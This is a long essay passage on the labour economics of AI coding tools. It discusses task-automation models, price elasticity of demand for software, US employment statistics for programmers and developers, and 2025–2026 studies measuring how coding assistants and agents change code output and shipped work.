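Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus effect, in which the worker does fewer tasks and does them better. If a programmer has five tasks of eight hours each and AI takes over two, the other three get over thirteen hours each. The quality of each of those three rises to 1.67 times its earlier level. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, output rises to 4.6 times its earlier level if the AI does its two tasks as well as the programmer did. Even if the AI is only half as good at each, output still rises by about 16 per cent.

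Each handover also requires a better AI than the last. Leaving costs aside, the model implies that the first of the five handovers is worthwhile once the AI reaches 41 per cent of the programmer's original quality. The next three require 53, 74 and 125 per cent, and the last requires 500 per cent because she is then spending her whole week on the one remaining task. In this model, if AI improves steadily, automation can move quickly through the first few tasks and then stall.

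The weak point is the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A programmer who thinks about a booking form for thirteen hours instead of eight will not design one that is 1.67 times as good, and after a certain point extra hours add nothing. The focus effect then ends, and either she goes back to producing more features, as in the worked week, or her employer pays for fewer hours.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that "exposure" scores, which rate occupations by the fraction of their tasks that AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that a company's incentive to automate a task depends on what else is in the job. A company that pays $10 million to automate one task out of twenty still has to employ someone for the other nineteen, but if it pays the same to automate the only task left,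 it saves the whole wage. By this reasoning, long-distance truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, are more at risk than management consultants, even though the drivers have lower exposure scores. Programmers are more like the consultants for now. But one reader of the essay took the model to imply that this can change abruptly for office workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not."

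People will not necessarily keep the tasks they do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies work made up of consecutive steps, where a company can give AI a run of steps, called a chain. It shows that the cheapest arrangement may give AI a step that people do better, if AI already does the steps on either side. For example, an engineer might be better than an agent at interpreting a failed test, but stopping the agent to ask could cost more than letting it guess. The paper also finds that in practice AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones. If this is right, debugging is harder for people to keep, because it comes between writing code and running tests. Deciding what to build and accepting the result are easier to keep, because they come before and after the chain.

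Automating coding can affect two programmers in the same office very differently. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends Kremer's model to workers who each do two tasks and whose output is the square root of the product of their two skills. Strong workers tend to end up in the same firms, so colleagues are often about equally productive overall but good at different things. If one programmer scores 9 at coding and 4 at judgement, and a colleague scores 4 and 9, each produces 6. If AI then does the coding for both at a level of 9, the colleague's output rises to 9 while the first programmer's stays at 6.

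### Cheap prediction and valuable judgement

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They describe AI as a fall in the price of prediction, which they define as using the information one has to produce the information one lacks. A language model that writes code is predicting what code would match the description. When the price of something falls, people use more of it and also want more of whatever goes with it. They argue that cheaper prediction therefore increases the demand for judgement, meaning knowledge of how much the possible results are worth.

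Automating prediction can create decisions that nobody needed to make before. A veterinary practice that can't predict which owners will miss their appointments treats them all alike. Once its booking software can predict who is likely to miss one, somebody has to decide whether to phone those owners, charge them a deposit or book two animals into the same slot, weighing the risk of an empty half-hour against the risk of an angry customer.

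Automating part of a job can also remove the value of a remaining skill. Suppose a tenth of a company's software changes contain a fault. Releasing a sound change earns £10,000, and releasing a faulty one costs either £20,000 or £200,000, depending on what breaks. If the company can't tell which changes are faulty, it should release them all if the lower cost applies, for an average gain of £7,000 per change, and hold them all back if the higher cost applies, because releasing them would lose £11,000 per change on average. An experienced engineer who knows which cost applies is therefore worth a lot. If an AI tool can then detect every fault, the company releases the sound changes and holds back the rest whichever cost applies, so the engineer's knowledge no longer affects the decision.

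The three economists have since qualified their claim. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) models cognitive tools as substitutes for skill in carrying out a task, and distinguishes between two kinds of judgement. In the model, better tools always raise the value of spotting an opportunity to start or improve something, as when a programmer realises that vets want text-message reminders. They may or may not raise the value of knowing which action is best in a given situation, which for a programmer can depend on knowing how much damage a fault would do.

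### The average programmer and the next one

The objection to Autor that Equitable Growth published in February 2015 depends on the difference between marginal product and average product, which is total output divided by the number of workers. Economists call a machine a complement to labour only if it raises the marginal product, and Autor's example of construction workers shows only a rise in the average. The objection's writer was very probably Brad DeLong, a Berkeley economist who signed another post about Autor on the same site that October, *Must-Read* (2015).

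Average and marginal product can easily move in opposite directions. Ten programmers producing four features a week each make forty between them. Suppose AI lets each make 6.7, but the company's one product manager can specify only fifty a week. The average rises from four to five, while the marginal product falls to zero because eight programmers could make all fifty without the other two. Scott's Mixtape quotes a 2024 article in which Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use power looms and weavers to show that a new technology can lower workers' marginal productivity while raising their average.

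Autor's best reply is the O-ring argument, which appeared a few months after the objection and does concern marginal value. It shows that doing the human step better is worth more when the other steps are done well, but not that adding a second person to that step is worth more. A contractor with an excavator has good reason to pay for a careful driver but none to hire a second, so Autor can be right about the driver's wage and the objection right about the demand for drivers.

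Autor (2026), in the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, models output as depending on computing power and on several groups of workers, each of which does some of the tasks that computers can't. A group's marginal product equals its share of those tasks multiplied by total output per member of the group. If that share stays constant, anything that raises output per member raises the marginal product by the same proportion.

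Labour's share of the value doesn't usually stay constant, however, because automation takes tasks away from workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation always reduces the labour share. Suppose that programmers receive 60 per cent of the value of the software they make, and that free coding raises output per programmer by 67 per cent while the price of a feature stays the same. If their share falls to 45 per cent, their hourly pay rises by a quarter. If it falls to 30 per cent, their pay drops by about a sixth. Their pay is unchanged if their share falls to 36 per cent, a drop of two-fifths, which is the fraction of the work that the tool took over. A fall in the price of features would make things worse for programmers unless customers bought a lot more.

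The objection included a graph of the falling labour share in American business as evidence that labour had become a substitute for computers. The graph alone doesn't show this, since a smaller share of a much larger output can still mean higher pay. Job advertisements are more direct evidence. *The Remainder Effect*, a 2022 paper from Boston University, found that after automating something, employers advertised for more detailed skills and offered 8.7 per cent more pay, in both routine and non-routine jobs and whether or not the job needed a degree. This supports Autor's argument that the remaining work can become more valuable, but the paper covers only the jobs that employers went on to advertise.

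### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, think that which tasks a machine removes matters more than how much time they took, the only difference between tasks the argument has considered so far. Any job combines tasks that need scarce knowledge with chores that most people could do. If a machine takes over the chores, only people with the scarce knowledge can do the remaining work, and they can charge more for it. If it takes over the difficult tasks instead, far more people can do what is left, and their competition holds pay down.

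For example, computers took over accounting clerks' routine bookkeeping and left them the problem-solving. In the same period, computers took over inventory clerks' pricing and record-keeping, which had required some training, and left them the counting and stacking.

| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed in the US | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 |
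| Stock and inventory clerks employed in the US | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Their real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations about four decades apart. They matched tasks by meaning to find which had disappeared and which were new, and scored each task by its vocabulary, assuming that rare words tied to one field are a sign of expert work. Their essay *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) reports that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by 18 per cent, while employment tended to fall. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks employed fewer people, although their pay didn't fall.

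The number of accounting clerks might have fallen because businesses need only so much bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson concede this is plausible, since their model assumes that customers buy much more of a service when it gets cheaper. Online shopping must also have created many warehouse jobs. But changes in demand alone would have moved pay and employment in the same direction, and for both kinds of clerk they moved in opposite directions. Changes in who could do the work explain that better.

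For programmers, the effect of automation depends heavily on whether writing code is the easy or the hard part of the job. Autor and Thompson say it can be either. Basic coding may be a chore for a senior engineer and the main expertise of a junior developer, so the same tool can raise the senior's pay and cut the junior's. The official distinction between software engineers and programmers fits this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor note that programming already pays much less than software engineering because people see it as grunt work.

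Coding is less obviously a chore, even for senior engineers. One test is whether someone who never learned to code could do the rest of the job. The manager of a veterinary practice knows better than a programmer what a reminder should say and when to send it. If only decisions like that remain, plenty of people can make them, and programmers are in the position of the inventory clerks. But the manager doesn't know whether the software will lose an appointment when two receptionists save one at the same moment. As long as somebody has to know that, the expertise is still scarce, and programmers are more like the accounting clerks. Narayanan and Kapoor take this view. They point out that people expected FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL to let everyone program, and say the obstacle was always the skilled judgement needed to make good decisions and take responsibility for them, rather than the syntax.

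That is a fair description of programming up to now, but it depends on AI needing someone to check for the lost appointment. The order in which AI takes over tasks could also matter. Autor and Thompson describe how software took the thinking out of warehouse jobs, and how robots may now take over the lifting, leaving fewer jobs that are more technical and better paid. For programmers, the order could be reversed. Coding assistants began with boilerplate, which made experienced people more valuable, and agents are now starting to do design and debugging. If so, a few years of rising pay for senior engineers would be poor evidence of what they will earn later.

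Employers can also change what belongs in a job, which Autor and Thompson's model takes as given. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) lets firms choose which tasks go into each job, and finds that pay then follows the most expert task left in a job. He also finds that a firm may protect a senior job and abolish the less expert job that included the automated task. At the company that sells software to vets, the experienced programmer would keep her job and supervise several agents, and the company would not hire a replacement for the junior who used to build the simpler features.

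## Whether cheaper code means more work for programmers

A company that decides not to replace a junior programmer is assuming that it will sell about as much software as before. If cheaper features brought in enough new orders, it might still need the junior. Economists measure how buyers respond to price by the price elasticity of demand, *e*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. When the price falls, customers spend more in total if *e* is above 1, the same if it is 1, and less if it is below 1.

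### The arithmetic of hours

Suppose a feature takes *h* hours to make and customers buy *Q* features, which gives programmers *Q* × *h* hours of work. AI then divides the hours per feature by a factor *g*, and the seller divides the price by the same factor. Each one per cent cut in price raises purchases by about *e* per cent, so enough small cuts to divide the price by *g* multiply purchases by *g*ᵉ. Total work becomes

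(*Q* × *g*ᵉ) × (*h*/*g*) = *Q* × *h* × *g*ᵉ⁻¹

Programmers' hours are therefore multiplied by *g*ᵉ⁻¹. When AI cuts a feature from ten hours to six, as in the example week, *g* is 1.67. The table shows the result if the price of a £100 feature falls to £60, in proportion to the work, and if it falls only to £80.

| Elasticity | Features bought at £60 | Programmers' hours at £60 | Programmers' hours at £80 |
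|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | −40% | −40% |
| 0.5 | 1.29 times as many | −23% | −33% |
| 1 | 1.67 times as many | no change | −25% |
| 2 | 2.78 times as many | +67% | −6% |

The rule assumes that programmers' time is the only cost and that customers get the whole saving. The £80 column covers cases where one of these assumptions fails. A seller with few rivals may keep half of the saving as profit, or programmers' time may be only half the cost of a feature, with the rest going on servers, sales, support and the AI. In both cases the price is £80, and the elasticity must be about 2.3 for programmers' hours to hold steady. The rule also assumes that hourly pay stays the same. If orders rise sharply and companies compete for staff, some of the gain goes to programmers as higher pay instead of more hours.

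Programmers make a software product once, and the seller copies it for almost nothing. If a cheaper booking system attracts twice as many vets, the company sells twice as many subscriptions but needs hardly any more programming. The quantity *Q* that matters for employment is therefore the number of features and programs that somebody pays a programmer to make. Extra customers help programmers only indirectly, by creating a larger market that can justify features that were too specialised before.

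The formula fails if AI also takes over the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of 2, cutting the human time per feature from ten hours to half an hour would give programmers twenty times as much work, because customers would buy four hundred times as many features. If AI then did the last half-hour too, programmers would have no work. Customers are unlikely to want four hundred times as many features, so the elasticity would probably fall well before demand grew that much.

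### Coal, cloth and food

People who expect AI to create programming jobs often cite Jevons' paradox. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, summarises the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons as arguing that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and so more widely used. The paradox is the case where *e* is above 1 in the formula, with coal in place of programmers' hours. If engines need half the coal for the same work, total coal use rises when people want more than twice as much work from them and falls when they want less than that.

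The Jevons paradox therefore doesn't settle whether programmers will have more work, because it appears only if demand is elastic enough, which is the point in dispute. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies the paradox to software as a "heuristic frame of reference" and treats the size of the response as an open empirical question. It explains that the response could be large because cost, rather than technical feasibility, now limits many possible programs, so each fall in cost makes more of them worth building. The economics writer Noah Smith is more confident. In Noahpinion's *Will AI take away the coding jobs?*, he expects AI tools to increase the number of coders because demand will grow, and compares these tools to the machine tools of the past two centuries.

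The best historical evidence comes from industries that went through both phases. Bessen (2026) points out in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that technology drastically reduced the labour needed to make cloth, steel and cars in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, yet employment in all three industries grew rapidly for decades. In earlier work, he calculated that machines removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century. That is a *g* of 50, so the mills could employ more weavers only by selling more than fifty times as much cloth. They did, though a growing population and the decline of home-made cloth must have helped.

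Automation had created textile jobs while cloth was scarce. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had full closets, and manufacturers already used textiles for many things besides clothing. Lower prices no longer brought in many new purchases, so adding similar machines cut employment. Elasticity of demand tends to fall as people get enough of a product.

Demand for food levelled off much earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast software with farming, where mechanization wiped out most of the jobs because people eat a fairly fixed number of calories, and even a 25 per cent increase led to an obesity epidemic. If farmers became 1.67 times as productive and the elasticity of demand for food were 0.1, farm work would fall by 37 per cent. The amount of software has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. This is good evidence that demand for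 software hasn't levelled off so far, but weaker evidence about the future, since cloth had also seen a century of growth by 1900.

### Earlier tools that promised to replace programmers

Parts of programming have been automated before. In 1954 IBM's engineers wrote that FORTRAN would virtually eliminate coding and debugging and more than halve the cost of solving a problem. FORTRAN let people write something close to ordinary formulas, which a program called a compiler translated into machine instructions. The designers of COBOL, around 1960, chose English-like wording partly so that managers could read programs. In the 1970s SQL's inventors hoped that people with no programming training would use it to query databases. In 1982 the consultant James Martin argued in *Application Development Without Programmers* that demand for software was growing too fast for professionals to meet and that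 office workers should build much of it themselves with simplified tools.

Martin was right about demand, but the simplified tools did not make professionals unnecessary. *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the United States had more than 300,000 computer programmers in 1980 and over 700,000 at the peak in the early 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor write that programming employment grew from almost nothing in 1950 to millions today, through all of these inventions.

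Fred Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* divides the difficulties of programming into *accidental complexity*, which better tools can remove, and *essential complexity*, which they can't. FORTRAN removed a lot of the accidental kind, because programmers no longer had to keep track of where the machine stored each number. They still had to work out what to calculate, and every new use for computers gave them more of that work. When Brooks wrote, people already had high hopes that AI would transform programming, but he did not expect it to bring a tenfold gain in productivity.

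This argument concerns *g* in the formula. Brooks set a limit on how much labour a tool can save, which also limits how many jobs it can eliminate when demand is weak. He did not estimate how much more software people would buy. His limit may not hold for a coding agent that turns a vague request into something close to what the customer wanted, because that agent has started to deal with the essential difficulty.

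The history is also weaker evidence about elasticity than it looks. Over the same decades, computers went from machines that only governments and large companies could afford to phones in most people's pockets. Cheaper hardware made more software worth having, whatever programmers charged, so cheaper programming can't account for all the growth in jobs. Changes in the law similarly helped bank teller jobs grow by letting banks open more branches.

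### Programmers and developers in official statistics

The United States had about as many computer programmers as software developers in 2000, but their numbers have since diverged widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* distinguishes programmers, who turn designs into code, from developers, who supply the designs. The following figures, in thousands of full-time employees, are from the Bureau's household survey, as published in the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's FRED tables, *Employed full time*. The table for developers ends in 2019.

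| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689 | 707 |
| 2010 | 429 | 973 |
| 2019 | 425 | 1,714 |
| 2022 | 422 | – |
| 2024 | 325 | – |
| 2025 | 352 | – |

The two occupations together grew by about half between 2000 and 2019, while programmers fell from nearly half of the total to a fifth. This looks much like digging, with a shrinking group who carry out other people's plans and a growing group who make the plans. The survey doesn't track individuals, so it can't show how many programmers became developers, and some of those who did may have changed only their job title.

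The timing of changes in programmer employment doesn't fit any simple explanation based on AI. In this survey, the number of programmers fell sharply in the early 2000s, around the dot-com crash, barely changed between 2010 and 2022, and then fell by 23 per cent in the two years after 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The flat period is at odds with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI merely accelerated a long decline. Rogelberg quotes Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, who thought the recent fall looked at least partly like an early effect of AI. He may be right, although the number recovered by 8 per cent in 2025, when the tools were much better. Surveys also measure small occupations imprecisely, and the count fell by 47,000 in 2016, long before language models could have been the cause.

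The official counts of programmers are not directly comparable. The Bureau counted 121,200 programmers in 2024 for its projections, compared with 325,000 in the household survey. The survey relies on how people describe their own jobs, while the projections rely mainly on how employers classify them. Many people who call themselves programmers probably have employers who classify them as something else.

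The Bureau's projections continue the divergence, but the expected growth in developers has become smaller each year.

| Ten-year projection | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | −9.6% |
| 2024–34 | +16% | −6% |
| 2025–35 | +10% | −7.3% |

The first row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the 16 per cent comes from O*NET's *National Employment Trends*, which republishes the Bureau's figures. The latest figure for programmers comes from Wagedex, a site that uses the same data. The Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects that developer jobs will grow from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035, or about 10 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. The Bureau expects the demand to come from AI, robotics, connected devices and computer security.

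The Bureau's projected growth for developers is still healthy, but it comes to about 1 per cent a year, whereas the number of developers in the household survey grew by nearly 5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019. The Bureau expects companies to automate programmers' repetitive work and move some of their more skilled tasks to developers. Median pay in May 2025 was $100,390 for programmers and $135,980 for developers. The exact percentages in the projections are uncertain, since the Bureau has nearly halved its figure for developers in two years.

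### Complaint letters and healthcare

Geoffrey Hinton's case for expecting job losses is also about elasticity. In The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), the interview in which he made the ditch-digging comparison, he describes his niece's job answering complaint letters to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes. It now takes five, because she scans it into a chatbot, checks the reply it drafts and occasionally asks for a revision. She can answer five times as many letters, so the health service needs a fifth as many people like her.

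In the formula, *g* is 5 and *e* is 0. Nobody complains to a hospital because replies have become cheaper to write, so employment falls by the full amount of the saving. Complainants have chatbots too and may start sending more letters, but that would be a separate effect. Hinton makes an exception for healthcare, which he calls much more elastic. He says that if doctors became five times as efficient, people could have five times as much healthcare for the same price, and there is almost no limit to how much they would take. That describes an elasticity of about 1, at which the number of doctors stays the same. Hinton thinks most jobs are not like that.

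Narayanan and Kapoor firmly group software with healthcare. They say demand for software is highly price elastic and nowhere near a ceiling, and they argue that nearly all cognitive work benefits from it. People are already making small one-off programs, for work or for themselves, that were never worth the cost before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more software to mean more engineers because they think AI can't easily replace engineers.

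Some software work doesn't grow when code gets cheaper. When a tax rate changes, the payroll program needs one update, however little it costs, and a lot of routine maintenance is like this. Other work could grow because people want software they don't yet have, such as a report a manager has wanted for years, a link between two systems that would save staff from retyping data, or a reminder feature that only vets with several branches would use. Knowing how programmers' hours divide between the two kinds would help settle much of the disagreement, but neither Hinton nor Narayanan and Kapoor give a figure.

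Bessen counts 2.5 million US software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. His count is broader than the Bureau's. Inflation-adjusted software output per developer, his measure of productivity, grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year, so employers needed more developers. Jobs increased between 2003 and 2025 while productivity rose by 150 per cent, and Bessen finds it hard to see why a further 50 per cent rise from AI would be different.

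Bessen gives no elasticity of demand, but his growth rates allow a rough estimate. If prices fell as fast as productivity rose after 2022, and if all the growth in output was a response to lower prices, the elasticity would be about 1.5. The second assumption certainly overstates the effect of lower prices, since companies would have wanted more software anyway as they moved more of their business online. If demand would have grown by more than about 3 per cent a year at constant prices, which is plausible for software, the elasticity is below 1.

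Software jobs grow whenever demand for software outpaces productivity, so job growth alone doesn't show that AI adds jobs. AI makes productivity rise faster, which adds jobs only if the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, it reduces job growth, though total employment can still rise. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists that fits the case below 1, with software employment still growing, but by about three percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. Demand may just be slow to respond, because companies need time to cut prices and customers need time to think of new uses. The study also doesn't count people who left to start their own businesses.

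### What people made and bought in 2026

People are producing more code. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that code uploads to GitHub, the main code-sharing site, rose by 80 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with an earlier average of 15 per cent a year. The number of new packages (reusable pieces of code) on PyPI, the main library for the Python language, grew by about 1 per cent a year in the two years after ChatGPT came out and by 23 per cent a year after coding agents arrived in February 2025. Coding assistants seem to have had little effect on these totals and agents a large one, though other causes, such as spam, can't be ruled out.

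*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to consumer apps competing for a fairly fixed amount of attention, whereas companies still have many manual processes that software could take over. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that part of the market is already close to full. A new game can succeed only by taking hours from other games, so cheaper development means more games but not necessarily more paid work making them.

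Malo and colleagues report that ready-made software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent of US investment in software between 2022 and 2025, while the share that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent. These figures seem reassuring for software companies, but government statisticians value in-house software by what the developers earn, so the statistics won't show it if the same staff now build twice as much.

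### Who would make the extra software

More software means more work for programmers only if they are the ones who write it. At a demand elasticity of 2, total hours rise by 67 per cent, but if people outside the occupation do 40 per cent of the new total, programmers work no more hours than before.

Customers have usually bought software rather than built it because buyers of the same package split the cost of making it. For that reason, Brooks thought the most radical way to save on software development was to buy software instead. Coding agents weaken that argument by making it much cheaper for customers to build their own version. Malo and colleagues use the term *software substitution frontier* for the functions that customers could build and maintain to an acceptable standard for less than they pay to buy them. In their model, the cost of building includes checking the program, moving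 data into it, hosting it, maintaining it and dealing with its failures.

Suppose a veterinary practice pays £40 a month for a service that texts reminders to owners, which is £1,440 over three years. The manager could build a replacement with £50 of AI use and ten hours of checking at £30 an hour. Over the same three years, hosting at £5 a month adds £180, and one hour of upkeep a month adds £1,080. The total is £1,610, so buying is cheaper, and it would still be cheaper if the AI cost nothing. If upkeep takes half an hour a month, building costs £1,070 and is cheaper than buying. These figures are invented, but they show why the price of code may matter less to the manager's decision than upkeep time.

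Some organisations already build software they would otherwise have bought. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents that Malo and colleagues cite, 32 per cent said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the function with coding agents. One purchase could be anything from a screen recorder to an accounting system, so the survey doesn't show how much money vendors lost. Narrow tools look the most vulnerable. When Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to Screen Studio, a simple screen recorder, they found six, all of which had appeared since February 2025. Another project attempted much larger software, using agents to write rivals to twelve major programs, including Photoshop and Excel. It produced 2.6 million lines of code in twelve days, but in its own plans it rated the typical program as 50 per cent ready for real work.

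Narayanan and Kapoor bet that lawyers will not write their own legal software, for the same reason that FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL did not turn everyone into a programmer. They also cite a dataset of open-source developers' work with agents, in which unsupervised agent changes introduced security holes at nine times the rate of human-only changes. Their history leaves out spreadsheets, though. Millions of people who don't have programming jobs build working models in Excel, some of them alarmingly important, and statisticians don't count these people as programmers.

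People who know the subject can also catch errors that skilled programmers miss. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised a coding agent and spotted a physically invalid calculation that had passed all its numerical tests. A programmer without physics training would probably have accepted it. The same physicist might not notice that a program loses data when two people save at once, so a lot of this software may need both programmers and subject experts for a while.

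Some customers that build their own software employ programmers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 10 per cent of US software developers work for software publishers, while 11 per cent work in finance and insurance and 8 per cent in manufacturing. A bank that cancels a subscription and has its own engineers write a replacement moves programming work from the vendor to the bank. If fifty banks do the same, fifty teams maintain what one team used to, and the total hours of programming could easily go up. A practice manager who replaces the reminder service over a weekend also takes work from the vendor, but nobody hires a programmer, so the work disappears from the employment figures.

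## What limits software output when AI writes the code

Cheaper code leads to more orders only if customers get finished software sooner or pay less for it. In the example of the ten-hour feature, a tool that writes all the code cuts the work to six hours if deciding and checking take no longer than before. Researchers can now test whether that condition holds, because software teams leave dated records of nearly all their work.

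### From request to release

Suppose vets ask the booking company for text-message reminders. Someone writes up the request as an *issue*, an entry in a tracking program such as Jira, and the team discusses what the feature should do, such as how long before the appointment to send the message and what happens if the owner texts back to cancel. A programmer works on a separate copy of the code, saving her changes in labelled batches called *commits*. When she thinks the feature is ready, she opens a *pull request*, which asks colleagues to review the changes. They comment, often ask for revisions, and eventually merge her copy into the main code. Customers get the feature when the company packages the main code into a *release*, a numbered version of the program.

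AI tools help with different parts of this path. A coding assistant that completes lines as the programmer types helps only with writing code. An agent that works alongside her also helps prepare commits. An agent working alone can turn an issue into a pull request, which a colleague still has to read.

### The decide-execute-deliver sandwich

Narayanan and Kapoor call their three-part division of software work a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI has compressed only the middle layer. The layers are kinds of work, and people switch between them constantly. For example, a programmer who discovers halfway through coding that one owner has three animals booked on the same morning goes back to deciding what the software should do. Once coding is quick, they say, three things limit output: deciding and specifying what to build, verifying the result and answering for it, and the deep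 understanding of the code, the business and the environment needed to do the other two well.

Their case for *deciding* as a limit starts from a lesson junior engineers learn early: specification takes surprisingly long, and rushing it causes worse trouble later. A specification depends on what users need, where the market is going, what the organisation cares about and sometimes what regulators allow. They accept that AI will take over some of these decisions. But a decision that every company can hand to AI no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder ones, and they see no limit to this because software keeps getting more complex. A reader of the essay who works on a product search engine described something similar. The engine is about as good as it always was, yet colleagues say it has "degraded" because they now expect a search box to understand what they mean.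 This argument gives good reason to think that some human decisions will stay valuable, but it doesn't show that they will take six hours a feature or that a company will need as many people to make them.

How much verification AI-written code needs depends partly on how reliable the AI is, and that is improving. But the law can require a person to be accountable for a program however good AI gets. Such a rule determines who is accountable, but not how many hours that person spends checking the program. The head of an accounts department, for example, is accountable for ledgers she has never read line by line.

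Understanding may be the most awkward limit, because programmers used to acquire much of it by writing the code. One response is to work in smaller groups. InfoQ (2026) reports an argument from the travel-booking company Agoda that five people can agree on a feature's purpose and edge cases in a way that fifteen typically can't. If that is right, the need for understanding limits output but also favours fewer programmers per product, a less comforting conclusion than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

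They even say that making the middle layer instant and perfect would change little from today. If they are right, the amount of code should rise a lot and the amount of shipped software only a little, and that gap should persist as AI gets better.

### Timing developers with and without AI

The best-known early test found that AI slowed developers down. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, ran a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers. They chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to METR (2026), the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers did not notice the slowdown, and on average they overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

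The 19 per cent slowdown that people still quote was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time and the new recruits 4 per cent less. A small slowdown is still possible for both groups, since the confidence intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the recruits.

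METR calls the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. METR thinks the early slowdown has gone, but the method that found it no longer works well enough to measure AI's current effect.

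METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more useful work they get done). The median estimate was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the question was phrased. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. A researcher may spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer, for a project that may hardly need it.

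Even the value figures look high. METR's own staff, who know about the 40-point error, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

### What gets shipped

Company records don't rely on people judging themselves. Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, covering about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Their staggered difference-in-differences design compares how firms change after adopting an AI tool with how later adopters and non-adopters change over the same months, much as the telephone study did with cities. Firms choose when to adopt, but Chen and Stratton argue that much of the timing depends on how long security checks,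 legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

| Change after a firm adopts | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Issues and whole projects finished | no clear change | no clear change; more than +12% ruled out |

Assistants had a statistically significant effect on only one of the three coding measures, raising commits, while agents had a significant effect on all three. These effects are averages over whole firms, including staff who never opened the tool, so the effect on an active user must be larger.

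The bottom row matters most. Firms with agents produced 23 per cent more pull requests but finished at most 12 per cent more issues. Chen and Stratton trace the gap to review. After a firm adopts agents, reviews take longer, reviewers leave more comments, and a larger share of the changes need revision. They also checked whether issues had become bigger by estimating how long each would take an engineer, and found no change in the average.

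Employment hardly changed either. For agents, Chen and Stratton rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total staff. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so engineering jobs could have fallen by a tenth.

Pull requests can't keep increasing indefinitely without more issues being finished. Either each issue now takes more changes to finish, or unfinished work is piling up. A team must eventually clear that backlog or stop adding to it. This is one reason to read these figures as describing one period rather than a permanent ratio.

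*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* shows the same pattern in more detail. Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who uses its tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a non-adopter from the same year might be using AI privately. The table gives output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. The last column also includes agents that work alone.

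| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All the tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

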